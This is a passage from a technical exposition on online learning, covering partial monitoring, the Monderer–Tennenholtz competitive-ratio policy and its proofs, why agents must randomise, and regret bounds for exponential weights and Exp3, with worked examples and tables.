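A designer can prove that no policy secures a target by finding two environments that give the agent the same feedback with the same probabilities whatever the agent does, and showing that no way of playing meets the target in both. Each environment consists of a payoff table and a strategy of Nature.

Research on partial monitoring has turned this idea into a calculation. In that model the agent knows how its losses and its feedback depend on the outcome, but it sees only the feedback. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed a classification of all finite games of this kind. The test asks whether the agent can estimate the difference in loss between two competing actions from the feedback it gets by trying various actions. Formally, there must be a function w such that, for every outcome o,

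$$L(a,o)-L(b,o)=\sum_{c} w\bigl(c,\Phi(c,o)\bigr),$$

where L is the loss, Φ is the feedback and the sum runs over all actions c. If there is no such function for some pair of actions that can tie for best, the game is "hopeless" and regret grows in proportion to the number of stages. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) gives the same reason as above: several actions could each be the best one, and the feedback cannot distinguish between them.

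The two tables with top and bottom fail this test. Let an outcome be a table together with a state, let the loss be 1 at a bad stage and 0 at a good one, and let the feedback be the reward. All six rewards are different, so w simply assigns a number w(r) to each reward r. Table I requires

$$w(40)+w(20)=-1,\quad w(8)+w(4)=-1,\quad w(1.8)+w(0.9)=-1,$$

and table II requires

$$w(40)+w(4)=0,\quad w(8)+w(0.9)=0,\quad w(1.8)+w(20)=1.$$

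In either set of equations, the left-hand sides add up to the sum of all six numbers. The right-hand sides add up to −3 for table I and 1 for table II, so no such function exists.

Better feedback can make a hopeless game solvable. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that answers questions with a cheap language model or pays for a stronger one, whose answers are treated as correct. The service learns whether the cheap answer was wrong only when it pays for the strong one, and this feedback is enough for the game to pass the test.

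In the repeated game against Nature, a second agent can supply the missing information. *Dynamic non-Bayesian decision making in multi-agent systems* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1999) shows that several agents who coordinate and share their experience can secure the competitive ratio from rewards alone, as long as they randomise. If one agent plays top while another plays bottom in the same state, rewards of 40 and 20 can only come from table I, and rewards of 40 and 4 can only come from table II.

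## Reaching the competitive ratio when past states are seen

A single agent can also get the missing information if it sees the state after each stage. Monderer and Tennenholtz's main theorem is that, for every δ > 0, such an agent has a δ-optimal policy for the competitive ratio. The policy's guarantee applies from a stage K that is at most polynomial in the number of actions, the number of states and 1/δ.

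### The policy

The agent usually plays an action that looks best so far and occasionally plays one at random. It keeps its own copy of the payoff table, which starts out blank. At every stage it does the following:

1. It gives each filled entry a provisional ratio, which is the highest payoff it knows in that column divided by the entry. Each blank entry gets a ratio of 1, the best possible.
2. It finds each action's worst provisional ratio. The actions for which this is lowest are "temporarily good".
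3. It tosses a biased coin. With probability 1 − δ/8 it picks one of the temporarily good actions at random. With probability δ/8 it experiments, which means that it picks at random from all its actions.
4. It sees its reward and the state, and fills in that entry if it was blank.

With δ = 0.1, the agent experiments at one stage in 80 on average. In the running example, where a pays 6 in both states, b pays 50 or 5 and c pays 100 or 1, a run might go like this:

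| Stage | State | Action | Reward | Worst provisional ratio (a, b, c) | Temporarily good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ | a | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | s₁ | b | 50 | 8.3, 1, 1 | b, c |
| 3 | s₁ | c | 100 | 16.7, 2, 1 | c |
| 4 to 89 | s₂ | c | 1 | 16.7, 2, 1 | c |
| 90 | s₂ | b (experiment) | 5 | 16.7, 2, 5 | b |
| 91 | s₁ | b | 50 | 16.7, 2, 5 | b |

After stage 3 the agent knows all of column s₁, where c is best, and nothing about s₂. When s₂ occurs, the agent plays c and gets 1, but it knows no other payoff in that column, so c still looks perfect. It keeps playing c until an experiment makes it try a or b in s₂, which has a 1 in 120 chance each time s₂ occurs. Here that takes 86 bad stages. Once the agent learns that b yields 5 in s₂, c's worst ratio rises to 5 and the agent switches to b, the action with the true competitive ratio of 2. If it later tries a in s₂,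 c's worst ratio rises to 6 and it keeps playing b.

The agent can't aim an experiment at s₂, because it acts before it sees the state. It therefore has to experiment all the time, including in states where it already knows every payoff.

The agent needs to know only its actions and δ to follow the policy. The number of states affects how long the guarantee takes to apply, but not what the agent does. Monderer and Tennenholtz add that minmax regret can be treated the same way. The agent would use losses instead of ratios, with a loss of 0 for each blank entry. In the running example, it would settle on c.

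### Why it works

A bad stage is either an experiment that went badly or a stage where a temporarily good action fell short. The proof limits each kind separately.

On average, experiments take up a share δ/8 of the stages. The proof allows them twice that. By a standard bound on sums of independent coin tosses, the chance that experiments take up more than δT/4 of the first T stages is at most $e^{-\delta^2T/128}$. Adding this up over every T from K on gives

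$$\Pr\bigl(\text{more than } \tfrac{\delta}{4}T \text{ experiments for some } T\ge K\bigr)\;\le\;\frac{128}{\delta^2}\,e^{-\delta^2(K-1)/128},$$

which is below δ/2 if K is large enough.

A provisional ratio is never higher than the true one, because the highest payoff the agent knows in a column can't exceed the highest payoff in that column. So the action that achieves the true competitive ratio, CR, has a worst provisional ratio of at most CR. Temporarily good actions have the lowest worst provisional ratio, so theirs is also at most CR.

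Suppose the agent plays a temporarily good action x in state s and the stage is bad. Then the true ratio of x in s is above CR, but its provisional ratio is not. Let y be the best action in s. If the agent had already tried both x and y in s, the two ratios would be equal. So either the agent is playing x in s for the first time, or it has never tried y there.

Monderer and Tennenholtz overlook the first possibility. They write that x stops being temporarily good as soon as the agent has played y in s, but an agent that has never tried x in s may still try it once. Their bound still holds, because if x causes two or more bad stages of this kind in s, the agent had not yet tried y in s when the last of them began.

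For x to cause m such stages in s, with m at least 2, the agent must therefore have failed to play y at each of the first m occurrences of s. Let n be the larger of the number of actions and the number of states. At each occurrence, the agent experiments with y with probability at least δ/(8n), so

$$\Pr(x \text{ causes } m \text{ such stages in } s)\;\le\;\Bigl(1-\frac{\delta}{8n}\Bigr)^{m}\;\le\;e^{-\delta m/(8n)}.$$

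There are at most n² pairs of an action and a state. If m is (8n/δ) ln(2n²/δ), the chance that any pair reaches m is at most δ/2. If none does, temporarily good actions cause at most n²m bad stages, however long the game lasts. K only has to be large enough for n²m to be at most 3δK/4. The number of bad stages up to any T ≥ K is then at most

$$\tfrac{\delta}{4}T+\tfrac{3\delta}{4}K\;\le\;\delta T.$$

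Each part of the argument fails with probability at most δ/2, so the whole argument fails with probability at most δ. Monderer and Tennenholtz instead calculate the chance of missing y given that experiments are rare. That condition makes experiments less likely, so their inequality doesn't follow as written. Adding the two failure probabilities avoids the condition and gives the same K.

### How long the agent has to wait

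The paper's formula for K, rounded up, is

$$K=2+\max\left\{\frac{128}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{256}{\delta^3},\;\; \frac{n^2\bigl(\frac{8n}{\delta}+1\bigr)\ln\frac{2n^2}{\delta}+1}{\frac34\,\delta}\right\}.$$

The first term comes from the limit on experiments and the second from the time it takes to discover better actions. Some values are:

| Actions and states | K for δ = 0.1 | K for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
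| 2 and 2 | 159,000 | 24.8 million |
| 10 and 10 | 8.1 million | 1.06 billion |

For large n, K grows polynomially, roughly as n³/δ². But an agent that makes one decision a day would still need over 400 years to reach the smallest of these figures.

The formula is very conservative. The 159,000 comes entirely from the limit on experiments, and a sharper bound, which uses the fact that the coin rarely leads to an experiment, would reduce that term to about 2,000. The second term would then set K, at about 37,600. That value still allows for the worst possible payoff table. In the running example, the agent can get stuck on a poor action for long only once, and each occurrence of the troublesome state has a 1 in 120 chance of freeing it. There is a 10 percent chance that this takes more than about 275 occurrences, so a K of about 3,000 would be enough for that table.

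The guarantee applies directly only from stage K onward, but it also limits the number of bad stages before then, because the count at stage K includes every stage since the start. With δ = 0.1 and K = 159,000, there is at least a 90 percent chance that no more than 15,900 of the first 159,000 stages are bad, though all the bad ones could come first.

The guarantee also does not limit how low the reward can be in a bad stage. If c gave a reward of one millionth in s₂ instead of 1, the agent in the run above would still have played c 86 times. An agent following the rule for the safety level would have stopped playing c after one such reward.

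The agent keeps experimenting after K. In the running example, one action in three is bad in each state, so in the long run about one stage in 240 is bad because of an experiment. A guarantee about almost every stage does not protect the agent if one such stage could ruin it.

Even if a run misses the deadline at K, its share of bad stages eventually falls to about δ/8 or less. With probability one, the agent eventually tries the best action in any state that keeps occurring, so temporarily good actions cause only finitely many bad stages in any run.

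### Why the agent has to randomise

The agent could experiment on a fixed timetable, say at every eightieth stage, instead of tossing a coin. But Nature could then show s₁ at those stages and s₂ at the rest, and the agent would never find out what a and b pay in s₂. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that every deterministic policy has a weakness of this kind. They use two tables with two actions and two states:

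| Action | Table I: s₁ | Table I: s₂ | Table II: s₁ | Table II: s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| Second | 30 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

In table I, the first action's ratios are 30 and 1, and the second's are 1 and 5, so the competitive ratio is 5 and the second action attains it. In table II, the first action's ratios are 10 and 1, and the second's are 1 and 15, so the competitive ratio is 10 and the first action attains it.

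Because the policy is deterministic, Nature can choose s₁ whenever the agent is about to play the first action and s₂ whenever it is about to play the second. The agent then receives only 1 in s₁ and 2 in s₂. Both tables contain these payoffs in the same places, so the agent sees the same history and plays the same actions in both.

When the agent plays the first action in s₁, its ratio is 30 in table I, which is bad, and 10 in table II, which is good. When it plays the second action in s₂, its ratio is 5 in table I, which is good, and 15 in table II, which is bad. Every stage is therefore bad in exactly one of the tables, and in at least one of them half the stages or more up to any given point are bad. No deterministic policy can be δ-optimal for any δ below 1/2. (Monderer and Tennenholtz state this for δ below 1/4, but their argument gives 1/2.)

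A Nature that fixes its sequence of states in advance can do just as much harm as one that reacts to the agent, because anyone who knows the policy can work out the whole sequence beforehand. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the same point about deterministic algorithms in general, since an adversary that already knows what the algorithm will do learns nothing by watching it.

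Randomising helps because Nature must choose the state before the agent's action is drawn. For instance, once the agent plays the second action in s₁, it receives 30 or 10 and knows which of the two tables it faces. The competitive ratio depends on comparing actions within a state, and Nature can prevent these comparisons if it can predict the agent's actions. The rule for the safety level never makes such comparisons, so it needs no randomness.

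An agent with a different target, the mixed safety level, doesn't need deliberate experiments, although it still has to randomise. The agent in *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) knows the highest possible reward, assumes every blank entry holds it, and plays the randomised choice that would be safest if this optimistic table were true. If nature keeps the agent away from the blank entries, the agent receives payoffs it already knows, and these give it at least about the mixed safety level. Otherwise, the agent fills in a blank. In the repeated game, for any shortfall α, either the agent's expected reward at a stage is within α of the mixed safety level, or its chance of filling in a blank is at least α divided by the highest reward. Bob's highest reward is 10, so whenever his expected reward is more than 1 below the mixed safety level, he has at least a 1 in 10 chance of filling in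 one of his four entries.

Optimism doesn't help the competitive-ratio agent in the same way. The agent also treats blank entries as favourably as possible, giving them a ratio of 1, but this makes only the untried actions look good. In the run above, the agent stayed with c because the blanks in s₂ gave it no evidence against c.

### When Nature reacts to the agent

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove their theorem for fixed sequences and then extend it to reactive Nature with a short argument. They take any strategy for Nature and consider the whole infinite sequence of states that results. They say that, given this sequence, the agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, because it would if the sequence had been fixed in advance. They then average over all sequences to get the result.

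A reactive Nature's later states carry information about the agent's earlier actions. Suppose that, in the running example, Nature shows s₁ until c is the only temporarily good action, then s₂ until the agent tries a or b there, and then s₁ forever. If s₂ occurs 200,000 times in a row, the agent must have played c at every one of those stages except perhaps the last, since otherwise Nature would have switched back to s₁ sooner. Given this sequence, the agent's probability of success is zero, but the paper's argument requires it to be at least 0.9.

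This example does not contradict the theorem, because a run of that length has a probability of about $10^{-727}$. But the theorem's conclusion is false for some other policies, as Bob's single coin toss illustrated, and this can happen even if the agent keeps experimenting. Suppose an agent follows the same rules except that it always plays *a* just before an experiment, and *a* yields 1 in both states. Against any fixed sequence, the experiments still fall on every state that keeps occurring, and if they are rare enough the policy is still δ-optimal. But a reactive Nature can use *a* to predict when an experiment is coming. It shows s₁ until the agent has tried all three actions there, and from then on it shows s₂ except immediately after the agent plays *a*. Every later experiment takes place in s₁. In s₂ the agent plays only *a* and *c*, which both yield 1, so it never learns that *b*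 yields 5. It plays *c* at almost every stage and has a ratio of 5, although 2 was possible.

The original policy gives no such warnings, because its coin tosses are independent of everything before them, and this is enough to repair the proof. Whatever the history and whatever Nature's strategy,

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{the agent plays } y \text{ at stage } t \;\big|\; \text{everything before } t,\; s_t=s\bigr)\;\ge\;\frac{\delta}{8n}.$$

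This condition involves only the past and the current state. Multiplying the chances of missing y, one occurrence of s at a time, again gives a probability of at most $(1-\delta/(8n))^m$ for m misses. Nature can decide when s occurs, and can stop showing it once the agent has tried y, but it can't reduce the agent's chance of trying y at any occurrence below $\delta/(8n)$. The limit on the number of experiments depends only on the coins, which Nature does not influence. Both parts of the proof therefore hold against reactive Nature with the same K.

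Later work on online learning treats this step more carefully. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) studies a learner that adds random noise to each option's past losses and picks the option that then looks best. If the learner draws the noise once at the start, a reactive opponent may be able to infer it from the learner's choices and exploit it. If the learner draws new noise at each stage, guarantees on its expected loss against fixed sequences carry over to reactive opponents. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) uses the same reduction for a learner whose strategy depends only on its opponent's past choices and fresh noise.

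These general results do not cover the competitive-ratio policy. Hutter and Poland's proof requires the learner to see the losses of all its options after each stage, so that its past choices don't affect what it knows. If an agent sees only the payoff of the action it played, each choice affects which entries it has filled and hence what it does later. *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* notes the same difficulty for its own algorithm.

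The repair is close to one in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, where the agent can ask a mentor what to do. That paper relies on a lemma that others had stated only for fixed sequences. The lemma's proof still works when the opponent reacts, because the agent asks with the same probability at every stage, independently of the past.

### From δ-optimal to optimal

The policy for δ = 0.1 keeps experimenting at one stage in 80, so it can't reduce the share of bad stages to one in a million, as an optimal policy must. Monderer and Tennenholtz build an optimal policy by running a series of policies with smaller and smaller values of δ, each for more stages than the one before.

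This is a form of the doubling trick from research on bandit problems. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) describes it as a general way to run an algorithm designed for a known number of stages indefinitely, by restarting it with ever larger numbers of stages. At each restart, the usual version discards everything the algorithm has learned, which can spoil finer guarantees, as *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out. In the repeated game the payoffs never change, so the agent can keep its table across restarts.

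Monderer and Tennenholtz say that their construction is easy to verify, but two details need changing. They run policy $m$ for exactly $K_m$ stages, where $K_m$ is the stage from which its guarantee applies, so each policy stops just as its guarantee begins. Each block is also much longer than all the earlier ones together, so at some point in the middle of every block, most of the stages played so far could be bad without violating the definition. The agent should instead stay with each policy until the next one's waiting time, $K_{m+1}$, is short compared with the time already played.

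The other detail is that the paper requires the failure probabilities only to shrink to zero. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... does this, but its sum is infinite, so infinitely many blocks could fail. Halving the probability with each block avoids this.

Here is a version that works. Let $\delta_m=2^{-m}$, let $K_m$ be the waiting time of the $\delta_m$-optimal policy, and choose the length $L_m$ of block m so that

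$$L_m\ge K_m,\qquad \delta_m L_m\ge K_{m+1},\qquad \delta_m L_m\ge L_1+\dots+L_{m-1}.$$

Suppose that the policies in blocks m and m + 1 both succeed, and consider any stage T in block m + 1. The blocks before m contribute at most $\delta_mL_m$ bad stages, even if all their stages are bad, and block m contributes at most $\delta_mL_m$ more. Block m + 1 contributes at most $K_{m+1} \le \delta_mL_m$ bad stages before its policy's guarantee takes effect. After that, at most a share $\delta_{m+1}$ of its stages so far are bad. The total is therefore at most $3\delta_mT$. The probability that at least one block from m on fails is at most $2^{-m}+2^{-m-1}+\dots=2^{1-m}$. Both $3\delta_m$ and $2^{1-m}$ shrink to zero as m grows, and neither depends on the payoffs or on Nature's strategy, so the combined policy is optimal.

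Covering every δ at once greatly delays the proven guarantee. With these block lengths, the proof would give the agent in the running example its guarantee for δ = 0.1 only after about 2.3 billion stages, compared with 159,000 for the policy built for δ = 0.1 alone.

Instead of using blocks, the agent can experiment less and less often, for example with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at stage t. Nature might hold s₂ back until stage 1,000,000, when the agent experiments at only one stage in 1,000. The agent would then play c in s₂ about 1,500 times on average before an experiment exposed it, but this is only 0.15 percent of the stages so far. A proof like the earlier one shows that this policy is optimal, and for the running example with δ = 0.1 it gives a K of at most about 140 million. The probability must not fall too fast. If it were 1/t², the agent would make fewer than two experiments on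 average in the infinite game, and Nature could wait until they were probably over.

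## Keeping the average loss against the best fixed action small

The competitive-ratio policy counts good stages and takes no account of what the agent earns in total. If payoffs are money, the total is what matters, and the usual benchmark is what the best single action would have earned on the same states. The agent's regret after T stages is the difference:

$$R_T=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,s_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,s_t).$$

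In the four-stage run, the agent played b, c, c, b while the states were s₁, s₁, s₂, s₂. It earned 156, and the best fixed action, c, would have earned 202, so its regret was 46. Playing c, c, a, a would have earned 212, for a regret of −10. Regret can be negative because the agent can switch actions and the benchmark can't. A policy does well by this standard if its regret grows more slowly than the number of stages, T, since its regret per stage then shrinks towards zero.

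### How predictable rules fail

Suppose the agent guesses a bit at each of T stages and earns 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. If its rule is deterministic, Nature can work out each guess in advance and choose the other bit, so the agent earns nothing. Either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would have been right at least T/2 times, so the agent's regret is at least T/2.

The most natural rule fails in this way. Suppose Bob serves whichever drink his wife has wanted more often so far, and tea when the two are tied. If she wants coffee, tea, coffee, tea and so on, he is wrong every evening and earns 1 each time, while always serving either drink would have averaged 5.5.

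Randomness alone does not keep regret small. If the bit is always 1, an agent that guesses by tossing a fair coin at every stage is right half the time on average, so its expected regret is again T/2. The agent has to favour actions that have done well without becoming predictable.

### From Hannan and Blackwell to exponential weights

Hannan's player kept this average loss small by smoothing its best reply to nature's past moves, so that one more observation changes its probabilities only slightly. Blackwell's 1956 theorem gives another way to do this. After each stage, the agent lists how much more each of its N actions would have earned than it did. Its regret per stage is the largest entry in the average of these lists, so the aim is to keep every entry of the average close to zero or below.

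*Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2018) restates Blackwell's condition for such targets. The agent can force the average list towards a closed convex set exactly when, for every probability distribution over Nature's choices, some randomised action puts the expected list inside the set. This is easily checked here, because an agent that knew the distribution could play the best action against it, and no other action would do better on average. Blackwell's theorem then gives a strategy for an agent that doesn't know the distribution, even when Nature's choices don't follow one.

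To keep regret small, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret so far, leaving out actions with negative regret. With rewards between 0 and 1, Blackwell's rate of convergence gives an expected regret of at most $2\sqrt{(N-1)T}$.

Exponential weights, which computer scientists developed in the early 1990s, has a much better bound when there are many actions. Rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and let $G_{t-1}(i)$ be the total that action i would have earned before stage t. The agent plays i with probability

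$$p_t(i)=\frac{e^{\eta G_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\eta G_{t-1}(j)}},$$

where the learning rate η controls how strongly it favours past success. (Multiplying each weight by a factor that depends on the latest observation has the same form as Bayes' rule.)

In the running example, a pays 6 in both states, b pays 50 in s₁ and 5 in s₂, and c pays 100 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. Rewards range from 1 to 100, so one rescaled unit is 99 payoff units. With η = 0.03, 100 stages of s₁ raise the probability of c from a third to about 78 percent, with about 17 percent for b and 5 percent for a. If 100 stages of s₂ follow, the probability of c falls only to about 76 percent, because the payoffs in s₂ differ by at most 5.

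### The bound and why it is tight

The proof follows the sum of the weights, $W_t=\sum_i e^{\eta G_{t-1}(i)}$. Let $g_t(i)$ be the rescaled reward of action i at stage t. From one stage to the next, the sum grows by the factor

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{\eta g_t(i)}\;\le\;\exp\Bigl(\eta\sum_i p_t(i)g_t(i)+\frac{\eta^2}{8}\Bigr).$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about random quantities that lie between 0 and 1. The first term in the exponent is η times the agent's expected reward at that stage. The sum of the weights starts at N, and after T stages it is at least $e^{\eta G^*}$, where $G^*$ is the total of the best action. Multiplying the factors together and taking logarithms gives

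$$\eta G^*-\ln N\;\le\;\eta\cdot(\text{the agent's expected total})+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

Dividing by η and rearranging gives an expected regret of at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta T/8$. A small η makes the agent slow to learn, and a large one makes it overreact. The best choice, $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln N}.$$

Over 10,000 stages of the running example, the bound is about 74 rescaled units, or 0.7 payoff units a stage. An agent that doesn't know T can shrink η as it plays. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives a schedule that increases the bound by a factor of only √2.

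The proof assumes that after each stage the agent can work out what every action would have earned. It can do this if it knows its payoff table and sees the states. An agent with perfect monitoring that starts without the table can fill every unknown entry with the highest possible reward, as R-max does. This never lowers the benchmark, and it overstates what the agent receives only when the agent plays an unknown entry, which can happen at most once per entry. The expected regret is therefore at most the bound above plus the number of entries. In the running example, the six entries add less than 0.06 payoff units per stage over 10,000 stages.

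No policy can improve on this bound for all N and T, even by a constant factor. Suppose a fair coin decides, independently for each action and stage, whether the reward is 0 or 1. Every policy then earns T/2 on average, but the luckiest action earns more. As Seldin explains, the excess approaches $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ when both T and N are large. With only three actions, the excess is about 0.42√T and the bound is 0.74√T, so a gap remains. The agent falls short without making any mistakes because it is compared with the action that turned out to be luckiest.

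The √T growth in regret also depends on the agent having to choose before it sees the state. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (2026) studies a measure of regret suited to players who take turns. It applies each stage's losses to both the choice the learner made beforehand and the one it makes next. Under this measure, the best achievable regret is of order ln N and does not grow with T.

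### Learning from rewards alone

An agent that sees only its own reward cannot update the totals of the actions it didn't play. Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", estimates them. It works with shortfalls, $d_t(i)=1-g_t(i)$, the amount by which each rescaled reward falls below the maximum. After playing an action at stage t, it uses the estimate

$$\tilde d_t(i)=\begin{cases} d_t(i)/p_t(i) & \text{if the agent played } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

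and then applies exponential weights to the running totals of these estimates, giving more weight to actions with smaller totals.

At the first stage of the running example, the agent plays each action with probability 1/3. If it plays b in s₁, its reward of 50 is a shortfall of about 0.505. Dividing this by 1/3 gives an estimate of 1.515 for b, and the estimates for a and c are 0. A single estimate is badly wrong, but the estimate for b is 1.515 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3, so its mean is 0.505, the true shortfall.

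Hoeffding's lemma no longer helps, because an estimate can be as large as $1/p_t(i)$. The proof instead uses $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$ for x ≥ 0, which leads to

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\sum_i p_t(i)\,\tilde d_t(i)^2\Bigr].$$

The squares look dangerous, but large estimates are rare. The agent plays i with probability $p_t(i)$, so the expected value of $p_t(i)\,\tilde d_t(i)^2$ is just $d_t(i)^2$, which is at most 1. The double sum is therefore at most NT on average, and the best η gives

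$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\sqrt{2TN\ln N}.$$

In the running example, this is about 2.5 payoff units per stage over 10,000 stages. The agent never sees a state and never learns which rewards belong to the same column. It only needs to know its actions, the range of its rewards and, for this choice of η, the number of stages.

An agent that works with shortfalls doesn't have to schedule experiments. Seldin explains that if the agent estimated rewards, playing an action would raise its estimated total, and the agent could keep playing a poor one. With shortfalls, playing an action can only make it look worse, so the agent tries the others too. The original Exp3 used rewards instead and had to mix in some uniformly random play.

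Low average regret over many runs does not rule out very high regret in a single run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, note that Exp3's estimates can vary so much that little can be said about how close the regret stays to its mean. A variant, Exp3.P, adds some random play and a small bonus to the estimates, and its regret is at most $5.15\sqrt{TN\ln(N/\delta)}$ with probability 1 − δ. For the running example with δ = 0.01, this bound is about 21 payoff units per stage over 10,000 stages and about 2 per stage over a million.

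Exp3's regret is close to the best possible. When the player sees only the chosen action's reward, every policy has a regret of at least $\sqrt{TN}/20$ in some environment. This is because some action gets at most $T/N$ plays, too few to tell a fair coin from one that is better by about $\sqrt{N/T}$. A later family of algorithms removes the factor $\sqrt{\ln N}$ from Exp3's bound and matches the lower bound up to a constant.

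A simple implementation of the method updates every probability at every stage. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) reduces the expected computation per stage to a constant, regardless of the number of actions, without weakening the bound. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (2026) sharpens the inequality in the proof by replacing $\tilde d^2/2$ with $\tilde d^2/(1+\eta\tilde d)$, so a very large estimate contributes in proportion to its size instead of its square.

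### Feedback in between, and feedback that omits the reward

Some agents learn the rewards of some, but not all, of the actions they didn't take. A website might infer that a visitor who clicked on one advertisement would also have clicked on similar ones. Researchers represent this by a graph that links each action to the others whose rewards it reveals. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the best achievable regret is then of order $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the size of the largest set of actions with no links between them. α ranges from 1, when every action reveals every other, to N, when there are no links and the agent sees only the reward of the action it chose, as in Exp3's setting.

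In partial monitoring the signal need not even reveal the agent's own reward. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) showed that, leaving aside some degenerate cases, games with two possible outcomes allow only four rates of regret. The classification that Lattimore and Szepesvári completed extends this to all finite games. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates are:

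| Type of game | Regret | Per stage, T = 10,000 | Per stage, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √T | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 4.6% | 1% |
| Hopeless | T | constant | constant |

A trivial game has an action that is best whatever happens. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) distinguishes the other three types by how much extra loss the agent must accept to learn. This loss is small in an easy game and large in a hard one, and in a hopeless game the agent cannot learn what it needs at all. In an easy game, the agent can compare any two neighbouring candidates for the best action by playing those two, or others that are also best whenever the two tie for best. Full information and Exp3's setting both fall into this class.

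Mannor and Shimkin, in *On-line Learning with Imperfect Monitoring*, describe a doctor whose patients have disease A or B. Treatment 1 cures only A, and treatment 2 cures only B. The doctor finds out whether treatment 2 worked but never whether treatment 1 did. This game is easy by the same test, because each use of treatment 2 reveals the disease and therefore whether treatment 1 would have worked.

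Now suppose the doctor learns nothing from either treatment, but can order a test that identifies the disease and leaves the patient untreated. The game becomes hard. If the doctor tests m patients at randomly chosen times, the tests add regret of order m. Basing the other decisions on only m observations adds regret of order $T/\sqrt m$. The total is smallest when m is about $T^{2/3}$, and is then also of order $T^{2/3}$. With 10,000 patients, the doctor would test roughly 460.

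Mannor and Shimkin also give an example of a hopeless game. A computer sends each packet over one of three links, only one of which is working. It never finds out whether the packet arrived, but the network returns a one-bit hint. The hint is always "a" when link 1 is working, always "b" when link 3 is working, and equally likely to be either when link 2 is working. The hints therefore look like fair coin tosses if link 2 is always working, and also if a fair coin toss decides each time whether link 1 or link 3 is working.

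If Nature chooses the first pattern with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, each link is up with probability 1/3 at every stage, whatever the hints are. Every policy therefore delivers a third of the packets on average. The best fixed link delivers all of them in the first pattern and about half in the second, which averages about two thirds, so the regret is about T/3.

The sender can still aim for a weaker target. Mannor and Shimkin's target is the best average payoff that the agent could guarantee if it knew how often each signal occurs but had to assume the worst about whatever the signals don't reveal. With balanced hints, this target is only 1/3. But if "a" makes up only 10 percent of the hints, link 3 must be up at least 80 percent of the time, so the target is 0.8. Their algorithm reaches the target in the long run whenever the agent's actions do not affect the signals.

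### What low regret delivers

Let q(s) be the share of stages at which state s occurred. The best fixed action in hindsight averages $\max_a\sum_s q(s)u(a,s)$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this is never below the mixed safety level, whatever the shares are. So

$$\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,s_t)\Bigr]\;\ge\;v_{\text{mix}}-\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{T}.$$

Baños and Megiddo proved that a player who sees only its own payoffs can achieve this long-run average. The bound for Exp3 also gives the rate. Bob's payoffs range over 9 units, so after 1,000 evenings he averages at least 5.5 − 0.5 = 5, without knowing how his wife reacts to either drink in any mood.

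This guarantee also holds when Nature reacts to the player. Exp3's bound then applies to the action with the highest expected total, rather than the best action in each run. That is enough because the expected shares of the states also add up to 1, so the best action against them earns at least the mixed safety level.

When Nature is not hostile, the same policy earns more. In the running example, the benchmark rises with the share of s₁. The last column subtracts the bound for Exp3 over 10,000 stages:

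| Share of s₁ | Average of a | Average of b | Average of c | Exp3 averages at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **6** | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 6 | **7.25** | 5.95 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 9.5 | **10.9** | 8.4 |
| 50% | 6 | 27.5 | **50.5** | 48.0 |
| 99.9% | 6 | 49.96 | **99.9** | 97.4 |

The last row is the case where the rule for the safety level ends up playing a and earning 6. In the first row that rule does better, because 10,000 stages are too few for Exp3 to guarantee 6. After a million stages the bound is only a quarter of a unit.

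If the designer knows that the states are independent random draws, the agent can do better still with UCB1, which plays the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its average reward. UCB1's regret grows only logarithmically in T. When s₂ occurs at random once in 1,000 stages, its regret bound after a million stages is about a tenth of Exp3's. But Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that UCB1's regret grows in proportion to T on certain fixed sequences.

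### Why rewards are enough here

Every policy that aims for the competitive ratio from rewards alone fails on the pair of payoff tables with top and bottom, but low regret is easy to achieve on both. If the three states are equally likely, top averages 16.6 and bottom 8.3 in both tables. A low-regret agent therefore plays top, the best fixed action in either table, at almost every stage.

The difference between two actions' totals is the same however the rewards pair up within states, so the agent can estimate each total separately. In terms of the test from partial monitoring, it can write

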